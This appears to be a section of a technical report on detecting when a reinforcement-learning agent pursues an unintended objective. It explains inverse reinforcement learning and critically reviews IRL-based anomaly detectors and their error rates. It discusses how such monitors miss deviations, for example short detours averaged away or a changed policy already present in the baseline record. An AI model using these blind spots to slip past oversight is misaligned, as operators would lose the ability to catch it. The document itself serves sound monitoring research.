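The DEEDEE paper's AUROCs for PEDM and DEXTER in tests with correlated noise do not count as a second measurement. Aljaafari and colleagues used the implementations of both detectors that Nasvytis and colleagues had supplied. In all 24 of these tests, their AUROCs for both detectors equal the earlier ones to two decimal places, and fresh runs with random faults would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

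As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of either study by Mittag and colleagues. Both are preprints, and the group that built the benchmark also designed the detector that came first. Some of their choices guard against bias. They declared three main comparisons before seeing any detector's results, and they reported that the idea behind ACTI had not worked.

The choice of faults is a more serious limitation of the ranking. Three of the four shared faults are edits to finished recordings, and only the stuck actuator affects what the agent does next. The AUROC of 0.958 therefore mostly measures how well ACTI finds corrupted data, and the lower figures for scaled movement are a better guide to changes in the environment. All the faults are synthetic and begin at a fixed, known moment. Severity levels are also not comparable between faults, so level-three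 noise may be much milder than a level-three stuck actuator.

Mittag and colleagues also did not include DEEDEE or the CVAE ensemble, both of which had beaten DEXTER in their inventors' own tests. DEEDEE has not been through the check on undisturbed runs either.

None of the nine faults changes the agent's objective, which in every run was still the reward it had learned in training. These results therefore don't measure how well a detector would detect a different objective.

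## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer an objective?

Scores such as PEDM's and ACTI's measure how unfamiliar a transition is, but they don't estimate what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, two landers might touch down gently, far to the left of the pad. The first steered for the pad until a gust blew it off course. The second was running the fuel-saving policy and never steered for the pad. Their landing spots are equally unusual, but only the second lander has the wrong objective.

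Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to tell the two apart by inferring a reward function that would explain each craft's actions.

### The inverse problem

Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates his definition. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment.

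Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, developed the first methods for Markov decision processes. If *π** is the observed policy, the task is to find a reward function *r* that satisfies

E[Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | *π**] ≥ E[Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | *π*] for every policy *π*

where *γ* is the discount factor. Under the inferred reward, in other words, no alternative policy would do better than the observed one.

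Nobody can check every policy, but with a finite number of states it is enough to check single actions. Jordan Alexander sets out the condition in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Call the action that the policy takes in each state *a*₁. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action *a*,

(*P*ₐ₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*ₐ₁)⁻¹ *R* ≥ 0

Here *R* lists the reward of every state, *P*ₐ holds the transition probabilities for action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. (*I* − *γP*ₐ₁)⁻¹*R* is the long-term value of each state if the agent keeps following its policy. The condition therefore requires the chosen action to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action would reach.

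A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test because it makes every policy equally good, and many less trivial reward functions pass too. Ng and Russell chose among them with two rules of thumb: the best action should beat the next best by as wide a margin as possible, and rewards should be small and confined to a few states. Linear programming can efficiently find the reward function that best fits these rules. But the rules are based on the researchers' idea of a plausible objective, and the observed behaviour does not confirm them.

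A monitor could instead learn to imitate the normal policy and flag every action that differs from the imitation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives a reason to prefer the reward function: even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. For example, a lander in a steady wind has to fire its side engine more often to reach the pad. A monitor that learned to imitate flights in still air would flag those bursts. A monitor with the right reward function could determine that the bursts are the best way to reach the pad, provided that its model of the environment includes the wind. Otherwise, the bursts would suggest that the lander is rewarded for burning fuel.

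### Features and weights

Most IRL methods simplify the search by assuming that reward is a weighted sum of a few features:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *θ*₁*φ*₁(*s*, *a*) + *θ*₂*φ*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *θ*ₖ*φ*ₖ(*s*, *a*)

For the lander, the features might be distance from the pad, tilt and fuel burned. Summing each feature over a trajectory *τ* gives a list of totals *f*(*τ*), and the trajectory's total reward is *θ* · *f*(*τ*). Only the weights *θ* are unknown. The inferred objective can include only the listed features, so it cannot show that a policy saves fuel if the engineer left fuel off the list.

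Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a learner whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's earns the same reward, whatever the reward's true weights on those features are. But many mixtures of trajectories have the same averages. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the mixture with the highest entropy, which shows no preference among trajectories beyond what the averages require.

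### Deriving the maximum-entropy model

Let *f̃* be the average feature totals in the observed trajectories. The problem is to maximize

−Σ *P*(*τ*) ln *P*(*τ*), subject to Σ *P*(*τ*) *f*(*τ*) = *f̃* and Σ *P*(*τ*) = 1

with each sum running over all possible trajectories. Introduce a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint, *θ* for the features and *λ* for the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to each *P*(*τ*) to zero:

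−ln *P*(*τ*) − 1 + *θ* · *f*(*τ*) + *λ* = 0

Solving for *P*(*τ*) gives

*P*(*τ*) = exp(*θ* · *f*(*τ*)) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ exp(*θ* · *f*(*τ*))

The multipliers *θ* act as the reward weights, and the normalising sum *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.72 times as likely. The model therefore allows for an agent that usually does well but sometimes makes mistakes, with mistakes that lose a lot of reward being rarer than those that lose a little.

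Suppose a driver can take three routes that differ only in how many miles of motorway they contain, and each motorway mile is worth 1 unit of reward.

| Route | Motorway miles | Total reward | exp(reward) | Probability | −ln *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The normalising sum *Z* is 11.11, and dividing each entry in the fourth column by it gives the probability.

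In practice, the weight is unknown and the trips are known. The standard approach is to choose the weights that make the *M* observed trajectories most probable, by maximizing the average log-likelihood:

*L*(*θ*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ *θ* · *f*(*τ*ₘ) − ln *Z*

The derivative of the first term is the observed average *f̃*. The derivative of ln *Z* is Σ *P*(*τ*) *f*(*τ*), the average that the model expects under its current weights. The gradient is the difference between them:

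∇*L* = *f̃* − Σ *P*(*τ*) *f*(*τ*)

If the driver takes route A on eight trips out of ten and route B on the other two, the observed average is 1.8 motorway miles. With a weight of 1, the model's expected average is 1.58. The gradient is positive, so the weight should rise. The two averages match at a weight of about 1.72, where routes A, B and C have probabilities of 83%, 15% and just under 3%. These probabilities don't exactly match the observed frequencies because the method matches the average mileage, not each route's share.

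If the environment has random outcomes, the formula also multiplies by the probability of each transition that occurred. Ziebart and colleagues treat this version as an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

They tested the method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each route with 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination. On average, the predicted route matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The method's predictions matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips.

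The test measured only prediction, but its results also matter for anomaly detection. A rule that raised an alarm whenever a driver departed from at least a tenth of the predicted route would have flagged 47% of ordinary trips. A usable detector has to measure how much a departure lowers the trip's inferred reward.

### Turning probability into an anomaly score

Negative log-probability does this:

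score(*τ*) = −ln *P*(*τ*) = ln *Z* − *R*(*τ*)

where *R*(*τ*) is the trajectory's total reward. In the example with a weight of 1, route C scores 2.41 and route A scores 0.41, so the difference in score equals the difference in reward. As long as every trajectory starts in the same place with the same options, *Z* is constant and ranking by this score is the same as ranking by low reward.

*Z* matters when comparing runs from different starting points. A lander that receives a hard initial push may be unable to earn much reward however well it flies, but its ln *Z* is also lower, which compensates for the low reward.

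The number of good options also affects the score. If a city has 1,000 equally good routes between two points, each has a probability of 0.001 and a score of 6.9, even though a driver who takes one has done nothing wrong. Route C, the worst of three, scores only 2.41. The real taxi trips had an average log-probability of −6.85, or about one in a thousand. Engineers therefore need to set the threshold using comparable normal trajectories, or score each trajectory by how much less reward it earned than the best one available. That difference is 2 for route C and zero for each of the 1,000 good routes.

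Random outcomes can distort the score too. A rare gust makes the flight less probable and raises its score even if every engine command was the best way to reach the pad. A monitor meant to check the objective can leave out the transition probabilities and score only the agent's choices.

Scoring choices one at a time can make a path look more suspicious merely because it includes an extra junction. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B. One path branches off at the start, and the other two share a first stretch before they split. A model that assigns probabilities action by action gives the first path 50% and the others 25% each, so their anomaly scores are 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39. The maximum-entropy model gives all three paths the same probability, so each scores 1.10.

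### Why the normalising sum is expensive

*Z* covers every possible trajectory, including those no sensible agent would take. A lander with four actions and 500 steps has 4⁵⁰⁰ possible action sequences, a number with 302 digits.

Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the end of the paths instead of listing them all. For each state, they calculate the sum of exp(reward) over all ways of continuing from it, using the sums already calculated for the next states. This avoids repeating the calculation for paths that pass through the same state. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and a single outcome for each action, a list would contain about a million paths from each starting state, whereas the backward calculation takes about 4,000 updates in total. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state, which is used to calculate the expected features in the gradient.

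This works for road segments but not for continuous readings. Even the coarse grid with ten intervals per lander reading has 100 million cells, so calculating 500 steps with four actions would take at least 200 billion updates. These updates have to be repeated whenever the weights change.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the sum from samples instead. They draw *M* trajectories from a known distribution *q* and weight each one by how unlikely it was to be drawn:

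*Z* ≈ (1/*M*) Σⱼ exp(*R*(*τ*ⱼ)) / *q*(*τ*ⱼ)

In the three-route example, if *q* gives every route a probability of one third, a single draw produces an estimate of 22.2, 8.2 or 3.0. Over many draws these average to the true value of 11.1, but any single estimate can be far off. If *q* instead uses the maximum-entropy probabilities, which round to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, every draw gives exactly 11.1. The maximum-entropy distribution is therefore the best sampler, but it is unknown until the reward has been learned.

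Guided cost learning resolves this by improving the sampler and the reward together:

1. Start with a random controller or one based on the demonstrations.
2. Run it to collect trajectories, and add them to the earlier samples.
3. Update the reward so that the demonstrations become more probable relative to the samples.
4. Improve the controller a little under the new reward, so that its next samples come from more rewarding regions.
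5. Repeat from step 2.

The controller learns from its own trials, so the method needs no prior model of the environment's dynamics. The reward can also be a neural network that takes the raw state as input, so the method needs no list of features. Finn and colleagues found that small batches of samples had to include some of the demonstrations, because otherwise training can keep raising the reward of the demonstrations while the estimate of *Z* barely changes.

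They tested the method on simulated tasks and on a real robot that learned from human demonstrations of tasks such as placing a dish gently in a rack. They report that it outperformed earlier methods, but add that for complex tasks with few demonstrations, the controller can be effective even when the learned reward does not describe the whole task well. Success at the task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate, and a detector relies on that reward when behaviour differs from the demonstrations.

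### Keeping several objectives open

A single best-fitting reward function hides how many others fit nearly as well. Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir start with a prior, which represents what is plausible before anyone observes the agent, and update it with each action. They assume that an agent with reward function *R* is more likely to take actions of higher value:

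*P*(*a* | *s*, *R*) ∝ exp(*α* *Q**(*s*, *a*, *R*))

Here *Q** is the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, and *α* expresses confidence in the agent's competence. Bayes' theorem then gives

*P*(*R* | observed actions) ∝ *P*(*R*) × Πᵢ *P*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *R*)

Suppose a lander is drifting away from the pad, and the two candidate objectives, reaching the pad and saving fuel, start out equally likely. An agent trying to reach the pad would fire a side engine with probability 0.8, and one trying to save fuel would do so with probability 0.2. Observing one burst raises the probability of the pad objective from 50% to 80%, and observing three bursts in similar states raises it to 98%. If each action were equally likely under both objectives, the probability would stay at 50% no matter how many actions were observed.

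*α* determines how strongly a mistake counts as evidence of a different objective. With *α* = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. With *α* = 5, it is 148 times as likely, so even a single mistake by a clumsy agent would count as strong evidence.

There are far too many reward functions to score each one. Ramachandran and Amir use a sampler that moves through them in small steps and spends more time on the more probable ones. Each step needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so the normalising constant cancels. They tested the sampler on simulated agents in randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One kind of agent learned by reinforcement learning but stopped short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The inferred rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's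 method. An operator might want to monitor agents like these, but the tests covered only small artificial problems.

Ramachandran and Amir reduce the distribution to a single reward function by taking its mean, because the distribution may have several separate peaks and the highest may not be representative. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a later objection that the mean can be a reward function whose best policy contradicts the observed behaviour. It is safer for a detector to score a trajectory under many sampled reward functions and check whether the scores agree.

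### Learning from ranked trajectories

The methods above assume that the observed agent is fairly good at its task. T-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), replaces this assumption with a ranking. Somebody orders a set of trajectories from worst to best, and a neural network learns a reward function that gives higher totals to the higher-ranked ones. For two trajectories *i* and *j*, the model is

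*P*(*j* is better than *i*) = exp(*R*ⱼ) / (exp(*R*ᵢ) + exp(*R*ⱼ))

where *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are their total rewards. Totals of 1 and 3 give a probability of 88% that *j* is better. Training adjusts the network until such probabilities agree with the ranking. It needs neither *Z* nor a solution to the agent's planning problem, because it compares only two trajectories at a time.

In every 2019 test on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, policies trained on the learned reward did significantly better than the trajectories they had learned from. The reward function had captured what made some trajectories better than others and extrapolated beyond the best one. *TROFI* (2025) applies the same reward learning to offline data and needs only some of the trajectories to be ranked.

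T-REX trains on random segments of trajectories, and a segment from a good lander flight may be worse than one from a bad flight, which adds errors to the comparisons. The reward function also depends only on the state, and the lander's eight readings do not record which engine fired, so it could not directly penalise wasted fuel.

When a person ranks the flights, the method estimates what that person wants rather than what the agent was pursuing. The ranking reflects the person's judgement even if the flights come from a poor policy.

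### Intended, trained and inferred objectives

Three objectives are therefore at issue in monitoring an agent:

| Objective | Definition | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | What the designers want | Human demonstrations, rankings, or the designed reward read in context |
| Trained | The reward that the agent received in training | The training code |
| Inferred | The reward function that best explains the agent's conduct | IRL on the agent's trajectories |

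The trained objective is the only one that anybody can simply look up, but it is not a reliable statement of the intended one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence instead. They assume that designers tend to write a reward function that produces good behaviour in the environments they had in mind:

*P*(designed reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(*β* × *G*)

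Here *G* is the average intended reward of the behaviour that the designed reward would produce in the training environment, and *β* is how good the designers are at their job. Bayes' theorem then gives a distribution over intended rewards.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that crosses a map to reach a target. The designer rewards reaching the target, prefers dirt to grass and forgets about lava, which does not occur on the training map. Any penalty or bonus for lava would have led to the same behaviour on that map, so the method treats the intended value of lava as uncertain, and a cautious planner avoids it. In simulation, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that optimised the designed reward as written, even when the robots had only raw sensor values and no direct indicator of lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended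 on a classifier that had learned to recognise only dirt, grass and the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method identifies where the designed reward gives little evidence of what the designers want, and they expect that settling it will require asking the designers further questions. For example, if the lander's pad never moved in training, the designed reward cannot show whether the designers care about the pad or the coordinates.

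To flag a deviation from intent, a monitor has to compare the inferred objective with an estimate of the intended one. Comparing their reward weights directly does not work, because weights of 10 for reaching the pad and 1 for saving fuel lead to the same best policy as weights of 20 and 2. Arora and Doshi note that two nearly identical reward functions can also produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which the two best policies differ is not enough either, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task.

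One recommended way to evaluate an inferred reward is to measure how much value is lost by optimizing it. This loss is how much less of the *true* reward the best policy for the inferred reward earns than the best policy for the true reward. In research, the true reward is known because researchers specify it in the test. A monitor would have to use its estimate of the intended reward instead, and any error in that estimate would affect its alarms.

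An operator with a good estimate of the intended reward could skip IRL and score each flight directly. A lander that settles far from the pad would immediately get a low score. Inferring the agent's own objective is instead useful for predicting what the agent would do in situations that have not yet arisen.

Comparing an agent only with its own past does not test it against the intended objective. An operator who infers a reward function from last month's flights and checks today's against it will get an alarm if the fuel-saving policy has since replaced one that aimed for the pad. If the fuel-saving policy was already running last month, today's flights will fit the inferred reward function and raise no alarm.

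## How is an inferred objective used to flag deviations, and how often is it right?

An operator can use IRL to monitor an agent in two ways. The operator can learn a reward function from normal behavior and raise an alarm when new behavior earns too little reward under it. Alternatively, the operator can infer a second reward function from the new behavior and compare it with the normal one.

Of the two landers that touched down far to the left of the pad, one was blown off course by a gust and the other never aimed for the pad. Scoring them under the normal reward takes only one flight each, but both may get low scores. Inferring each lander's objective could separate them, because only the one blown off course kept firing its engines to get back to the pad. This takes more data than scoring, so the alarm would come later. Most published tests score new behavior under a learned reward,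 and most of the available error rates come from those tests.

### Who did it first

At least two groups had used IRL for anomaly detection before Oh and Iyengar wrote in 2019 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had. Both groups' work appears in *Proceedings 2014 Workshop on Optimization Methods for Anomaly Detection*, edited by Chawla, Das and Gionis (2014). In a keynote abstract, Dragos Margineantu of Boeing describes an interactive method, based on IRL and linear optimization, for detecting anomalies and intent. He had tried it on real sensor data from moving ground targets and ships, but the abstract gives no results.

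The other example is a short paper by Janakiraman, Das and colleagues, most of them at NASA's Ames Research Center. They looked for precursors, the events that lead up to a known anomaly. Their data came from about 20,000 normal airline flights and about 250 that were flying too fast at an altitude of 1,000 feet. They reduced more than 400 recorded parameters to two, the aircraft's kinetic energy and its distance from touchdown, and used linear programming to find a reward function under which the normal flights did better than the fast ones. For a new flight, they compared the value of each state it passed through with the value under the best policy:

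Δ*V* = *V*(test flight) − *V*(best policy)

A negative and falling Δ*V* marks a stretch in which the flight was getting steadily worse. In the example flight, 11 of 56 parameters were outside their normal range during that stretch. The crew had lowered the landing gear a little early and the flaps very late, and domain experts accepted both as probable precursors.

Janakiraman and colleagues analysed only a couple of flights and describe the algorithm as in its infancy, so they report no detection rate. They also needed examples of the anomaly to learn the reward. The 2018 NASA slides *Incorporating Human Knowledge in Autonomous Systems through Machine Learning*, by Oza, Das and colleagues, still listed IRL and precursor discovery as ways to learn from past missions. The idea therefore predates Oh and Iyengar, but they did measure how often their alarms were right.

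### Ten estimates of the reward

Oh and Iyengar learn a person's normal reward function from recorded trips. A neural network computes the reward from the state (the person's position, the trip's starting point and the time since departure) and the action (the current velocity). The network's last layer splits into ten bootstrap heads, as in the grid experiment by Sedlmeier and colleagues.

Training follows guided cost learning, with one randomly chosen head supplying the reward in each round. The training trips may include a few anomalies.

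To score a new step, the detector averages the ten rewards and standardizes the result:

*n*(*s*, *a*) = (*r̄*(*s*, *a*) − *m*) / *σ*

Here *r̄* is the average reward over the ten heads, and *m* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all observations. This is a normality score, so low values are suspicious, and Oh and Iyengar set the threshold at −2. If the rewards for a person's steps have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, a step with a reward of 1.5 scores −2.5 and is flagged as a potential anomaly. For someone with the same mean but more varied habits, and so a standard deviation of 2, that step scores −1.25 and is not flagged.

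A second threshold accounts for the model's uncertainty. The detector calculates the standard deviation of the ten heads' rewards and raises an alarm only if it is 1.5 or less. In the example, the alarm would stand if all ten rewards were close to 1.5, but not if they were scattered between −3 and 6. Oh and Iyengar suggest that a person could check such uncertain cases. Without that check, the rule could suppress the alarm for the strangest behaviour, because the heads' rewards tend to vary most when behaviour is unlike anything in the training data.

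A trip's score is the average of its step scores, which can hide a short deviation. In a 100-step trip, a ten-step detour at −5 per step and 90 normal steps at 0.2 each average −0.32, far above the threshold. Individual step scores are more informative. In one of the paper's examples, they drop during an unusual detour and recover on the normal route back, so an operator could see where the deviation began and ended.

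The score also doesn't account for the best reward available from the same position, so a lander hit by a gust can score low even when it does everything right.

### Other people's trips and long taxi rides

The first test used GeoLife, a collection of GPS recordings from 182 people. Oh and Iyengar chose the ten with the most trips and learned a separate reward function for each. The recordings have no anomaly labels, so they inserted trips made by other people and labelled those as anomalies, along with some odd trips that they picked out by hand. They ran the test with two base rates:

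| Detector | Recall at 5% anomalies | Precision at 5% anomalies | Recall at 10% anomalies | Precision at 10% anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL with the uncertainty rule | 0.81 | 0.178 | 0.84 | 0.353 |
| IRL without it | 0.81 | 0.158 | 0.85 | 0.314 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.112 | 0.72 | 0.199 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.62 | 0.083 | 0.61 | 0.154 |

(Local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around a case with how crowded they are around its neighbours.)

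At a base rate of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 cases are anomalies. The version with the uncertainty rule catches about 41 of them and raises about 187 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 20%. Precision nearly doubles in the test with twice as many anomalies, although the false-positive rate is only slightly lower, at about 17%. If one case in a thousand were anomalous, the error rates from the 5% test would give a precision of 0.4%, or about one correct alarm in 240.

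The learned reward helped in this test. The recurrent autoencoder missed more anomalies than IRL and wrongly flagged about 29% of normal cases. But the test seems small, since every person's recall is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests ten anomalies per person, or about 100 in all. The comparison also somewhat favours IRL, because Oh and Iyengar chose their two thresholds after looking at scored example trips, while local outlier factor ran on its default settings.

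Two commuters who live in different places may make different trips with the same objective of getting to work quickly. The test therefore shows that the detector can recognize a stranger's movements, which is useful against a stolen phone, but it doesn't show whether the detector can recognize a change in a person's objective.

The taxi test is even further from testing for a change of objective. Oh and Iyengar learned one reward function for all 442 drivers in a dataset from Porto and defined trips of more than 50 minutes as anomalies. They cut off the ends of these trips so that length alone would not reveal them. Most were journeys across town, so the drivers were just taking passengers to their destinations.

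On the taxis, the uncertainty rule lowered F1 from 0.702 to 0.680. It raised precision slightly, from 0.924 to 0.936, but lowered recall from 0.566 to 0.534. With the rule, the method barely beat the recurrent autoencoder, which does not use rewards and had an F1 of 0.678. The full method's precision was far higher than on the GPS users, but the precision of local outlier factor also rose, from 0.083 to 0.478, probably because long trips made up a much larger share of the taxi test.

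### Learned reward as an input to a crash predictor

Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier IRL detectors depend on hand-tuned thresholds and give too little weight to delayed consequences. Their own method, TRAP, learns from simulated driving:

1. Add different amounts of random noise to a competent software driver, and rank the resulting trips from most to least noise.
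2. Learn a reward function from the ranking, as in T-REX.
3. Label each trip by whether it ended in a crash or off the road.
4. Cut a random length off the end of each trip, and make many shorter copies of the trips that ended badly. The label stays the same, so the network has to predict the crash from earlier driving.
5. Train DistilBERT, a compact language model, to predict the label from the sensor readings, the actions and the estimated reward at each step.

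TRAP therefore raises an alarm when driving resembles the run-up to a crash. The learned reward is one of its three inputs, and Bastola and colleagues report no version without it. A recurrent network they trained on the same crash labels reached an F1 of 0.656, compared with 0.822 for TRAP, but the two differ in more than the reward, so these results don't show how much the inferred objective contributes.

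TRAP was tested on more than 14,000 trips in the MetaDrive simulator, with the final steps trimmed so that it could not just recognize the crash. Fixed rules labelled a trip as anomalous if it contained zigzagging, sudden braking, sudden turns, frequent lane changes or tailgating. Some of these behaviours are mild. A turn counted as sudden at a sideways acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, the level at which a fifth of passengers in an earlier study reported discomfort.

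TRAP had a precision of 0.754, a recall of 0.902 and an AUROC of 0.90. We can estimate the share of trips that were anomalous, *b*, from its reported accuracy of 0.828. TRAP missed 0.098*b* of the trips and raised false alarms on 0.902*b* × 0.246/0.754 = 0.294*b*. These errors add up to 17.2% of trips, so *b* is about 44% and the false-positive rate is about 23%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, fewer than 4% of TRAP's alarms would be right if only 1% of trips were anomalous.

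F1 is also a poor guide at a base rate of 44%, because a detector that flagged every trip would score 0.61. Isolation forest had a lower F1 than TRAP, 0.688, because it caught only about 54% of the anomalies. But its precision was 0.949, and it wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of normal trips. At a base rate of 1%, about 19% of its alarms would be correct, five times TRAP's share. An operator who sees few anomalies and can tolerate missing about half of them would do better with isolation forest, the simpler detector.

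Bastola and colleagues also simulated rain, fog and faulty distance sensors. With heavy sensor dropout, which sets random readings to zero, TRAP's F1 rose to 0.877 and isolation forest's to 0.873, nearly eliminating the large lead TRAP had on clean data. The researchers suggest that noise can make normal and anomalous trips easier to separate.

### A rerun that came out backwards

In the same study, Bastola and colleagues reimplemented Oh and Iyengar's detector and ran it on the simulated trips. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when alarms match the labels perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when every decision is wrong. The detector scored −0.491, compared with 0.667 for TRAP.

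A negative value this large means the detector was informative, but in reverse, with the trips it flagged less likely to be anomalous than the trips it didn't. Its precision of 0.318 and recall of 0.579 imply that it flagged about 58% of the anomalous trips and about 98% of the normal ones. Swapping alarms and non-alarms would have given a recall of 42%, a false-positive rate of about 2.5% and a precision of about 93%.

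One possible explanation is that the reimplementation contains an error, such as a reversed sign. Another is that the learned reward did favour abnormal driving, perhaps because the software driver's own trips included anomalies. The threshold is also puzzling, because Bastola and colleagues say they searched for the one with the best F1, yet the rerun's F1 is 0.411, and a threshold that flagged everything would have given 0.61.

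The setting was also very different from the original. Oh and Iyengar's reward network took a few numbers about position and time, while each simulated car had 240 laser distance readings and 24 lane and roadside detectors. The rerun is therefore weak evidence against the original results on GPS users. But it shows that the method can fail badly in a new setting, and that an operator without labelled anomalies would have had no warning of the failure.

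### Detecting false positions

A car can also appear to deviate because somebody has falsified its position, an attack known as GPS spoofing. Yang, Ying and colleagues used IRL to detect such attacks in a 2022 poster, *Anomaly Detection Against GPS Spoofing Attacks on Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. They learned a maximum-entropy driving model from recorded trajectories and used it to predict the best trajectory for each situation. A decision tree then combined three measures into an alarm: how much worse the reported trajectory did on the learned objective than the predicted one, a normality score, and the average distance between the two trajectories.

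In a test with attacks on an autonomous vehicle's positioning, the detector missed 1 of 23 attacks and raised false alarms on 2 of 23 normal trajectories. It detected attacks in 12.7 seconds on average, and the attacks needed 28.7 seconds to succeed. In a test with attacks on a collision-warning system, it missed 1 of 35 attacks and raised false alarms on 2 of 49 normal trajectories. It detected these attacks in 2.6 seconds on average, and they needed 4.7 seconds to succeed.

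These results are good, but the tree was trained on known attacks, so they may not carry over to new ones. The samples are also small. With 2 false alarms in 23 trajectories, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 1% and 28%. The tests also never changed the driver's objective, which Yang and colleagues used as a fixed reference for spotting corrupted data.

### Outliers in the normal record

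All these methods need a record of normal conduct, but that record may include some abnormal conduct. In the example of the driver choosing among three routes with 2, 1 and 0 motorway miles, ten trips with an average of 1.8 miles led to a weight of 1.72 per mile, so route C, with no motorway, earned 3.4 units of reward less than route A. If somebody else borrows the car twice and takes route C both times, the average over twelve trips drops to 1.5 miles and the fitted weight falls to 0.83. Route C is then only 1.7 units worse than route A, so two unnoticed outliers have halved the difference in reward that would help flag the next one.

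Li, Shehab and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Outlier-robust inverse reinforcement learning and reward-based detection of anomalous driving behaviors*. As Bastola and colleagues describe it, the method learns one reward function for the majority of drivers while identifying the outliers. Each result improves the other. In the example, leaving out the two borrowed trips restores the weight of 1.72, which makes those trips stand out more clearly.

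Like the robust version of Mahalanobis distance, this approach is limited because it treats the majority as normal. If most drivers speed, a robust method will learn a reward for speeding and flag the careful drivers. According to Bastola and colleagues, the method also needs a threshold for each application.

### Values in place of a reward

*OIL-AD* criticizes IRL-based detectors for needing a known environment, a small set of discrete states and actions, or the chance to try actions in the environment. Its own method avoids these requirements by learning only from recorded normal trajectories, and it learns values instead of a reward function.

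A network reads the states so far and predicts the normal agent's next action. Its last layer produces a number *q*(*s*, *a*) for every action, and softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. *OIL-AD* treats *q* as the value of the action and defines the value of a state as the average over actions:

*v*(*s*) = Σₐ *π*(*a* | *s*) *q*(*s*, *a*)

Further training pushes *v* to rise at each step of every normal trajectory, because an agent approaching its goal should keep reaching better states. The paper proves that true values rise like this in some tasks, such as those where the agent loses a fixed amount of reward at each step until it reaches the goal.

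The detector then calculates two measures over a sliding window of recent steps. The first, action optimality, is how far the values of the chosen actions fall below those of the best ones. The second, sequential association, is the rank correlation between the state values and time. It is 1 if every state has a higher value than the one before, and 0.8 if the values are, for example, 1, 3, 2 and 4. An isolation forest learns which combinations of the two measures are normal.

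Action optimality is closer to imitation than its name suggests. Because the probabilities come from a softmax,

*q*(*s*, best) − *q*(*s*, chosen) = ln [*π*(best | *s*) / *π*(chosen | *s*)]

If the network assigns 90% probability to the best action and 3% to the chosen one, the gap is ln 30, or 3.4. The measure therefore shows how unlikely an action is under a network that has copied the normal agent. Like other monitors that imitate the normal policy, it could make a lander look anomalous for correctly adapting to a steady wind.

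One of the tests used a reinforcement-learning agent. The normal flights came from a lander policy that averaged 281 points, and 5% of the test flights were anomalous. *OIL-AD* caught all of the "policy anomalies" with a precision of 99.6%, giving an F1 of 99.8%. A recurrent autoencoder also did very well, with an F1 of 96.4%. The paper defines policy anomalies as the work of agents with a different policy or intention, but here they came from sub-optimal agents that averaged 57 points. The test therefore shows that the detector recognizes poor flying, but not that it would recognize a skilful policy with another goal.

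The other two datasets were harder. For taxis in Chengdu, the researchers replaced 60% of a normal trip with a long detour, and the detector had 84.0% recall and 77.2% precision. For cargo ships and tankers in the Bass Strait, recall was 63.9% and precision 28.7%, even though the detours added two degrees of distance, which is more than 200 kilometres in a north–south direction. The paper attributes the difficulty to the ships' varied behaviour, with an unlimited number of destinations, and one set of values cannot rise towards all of them.

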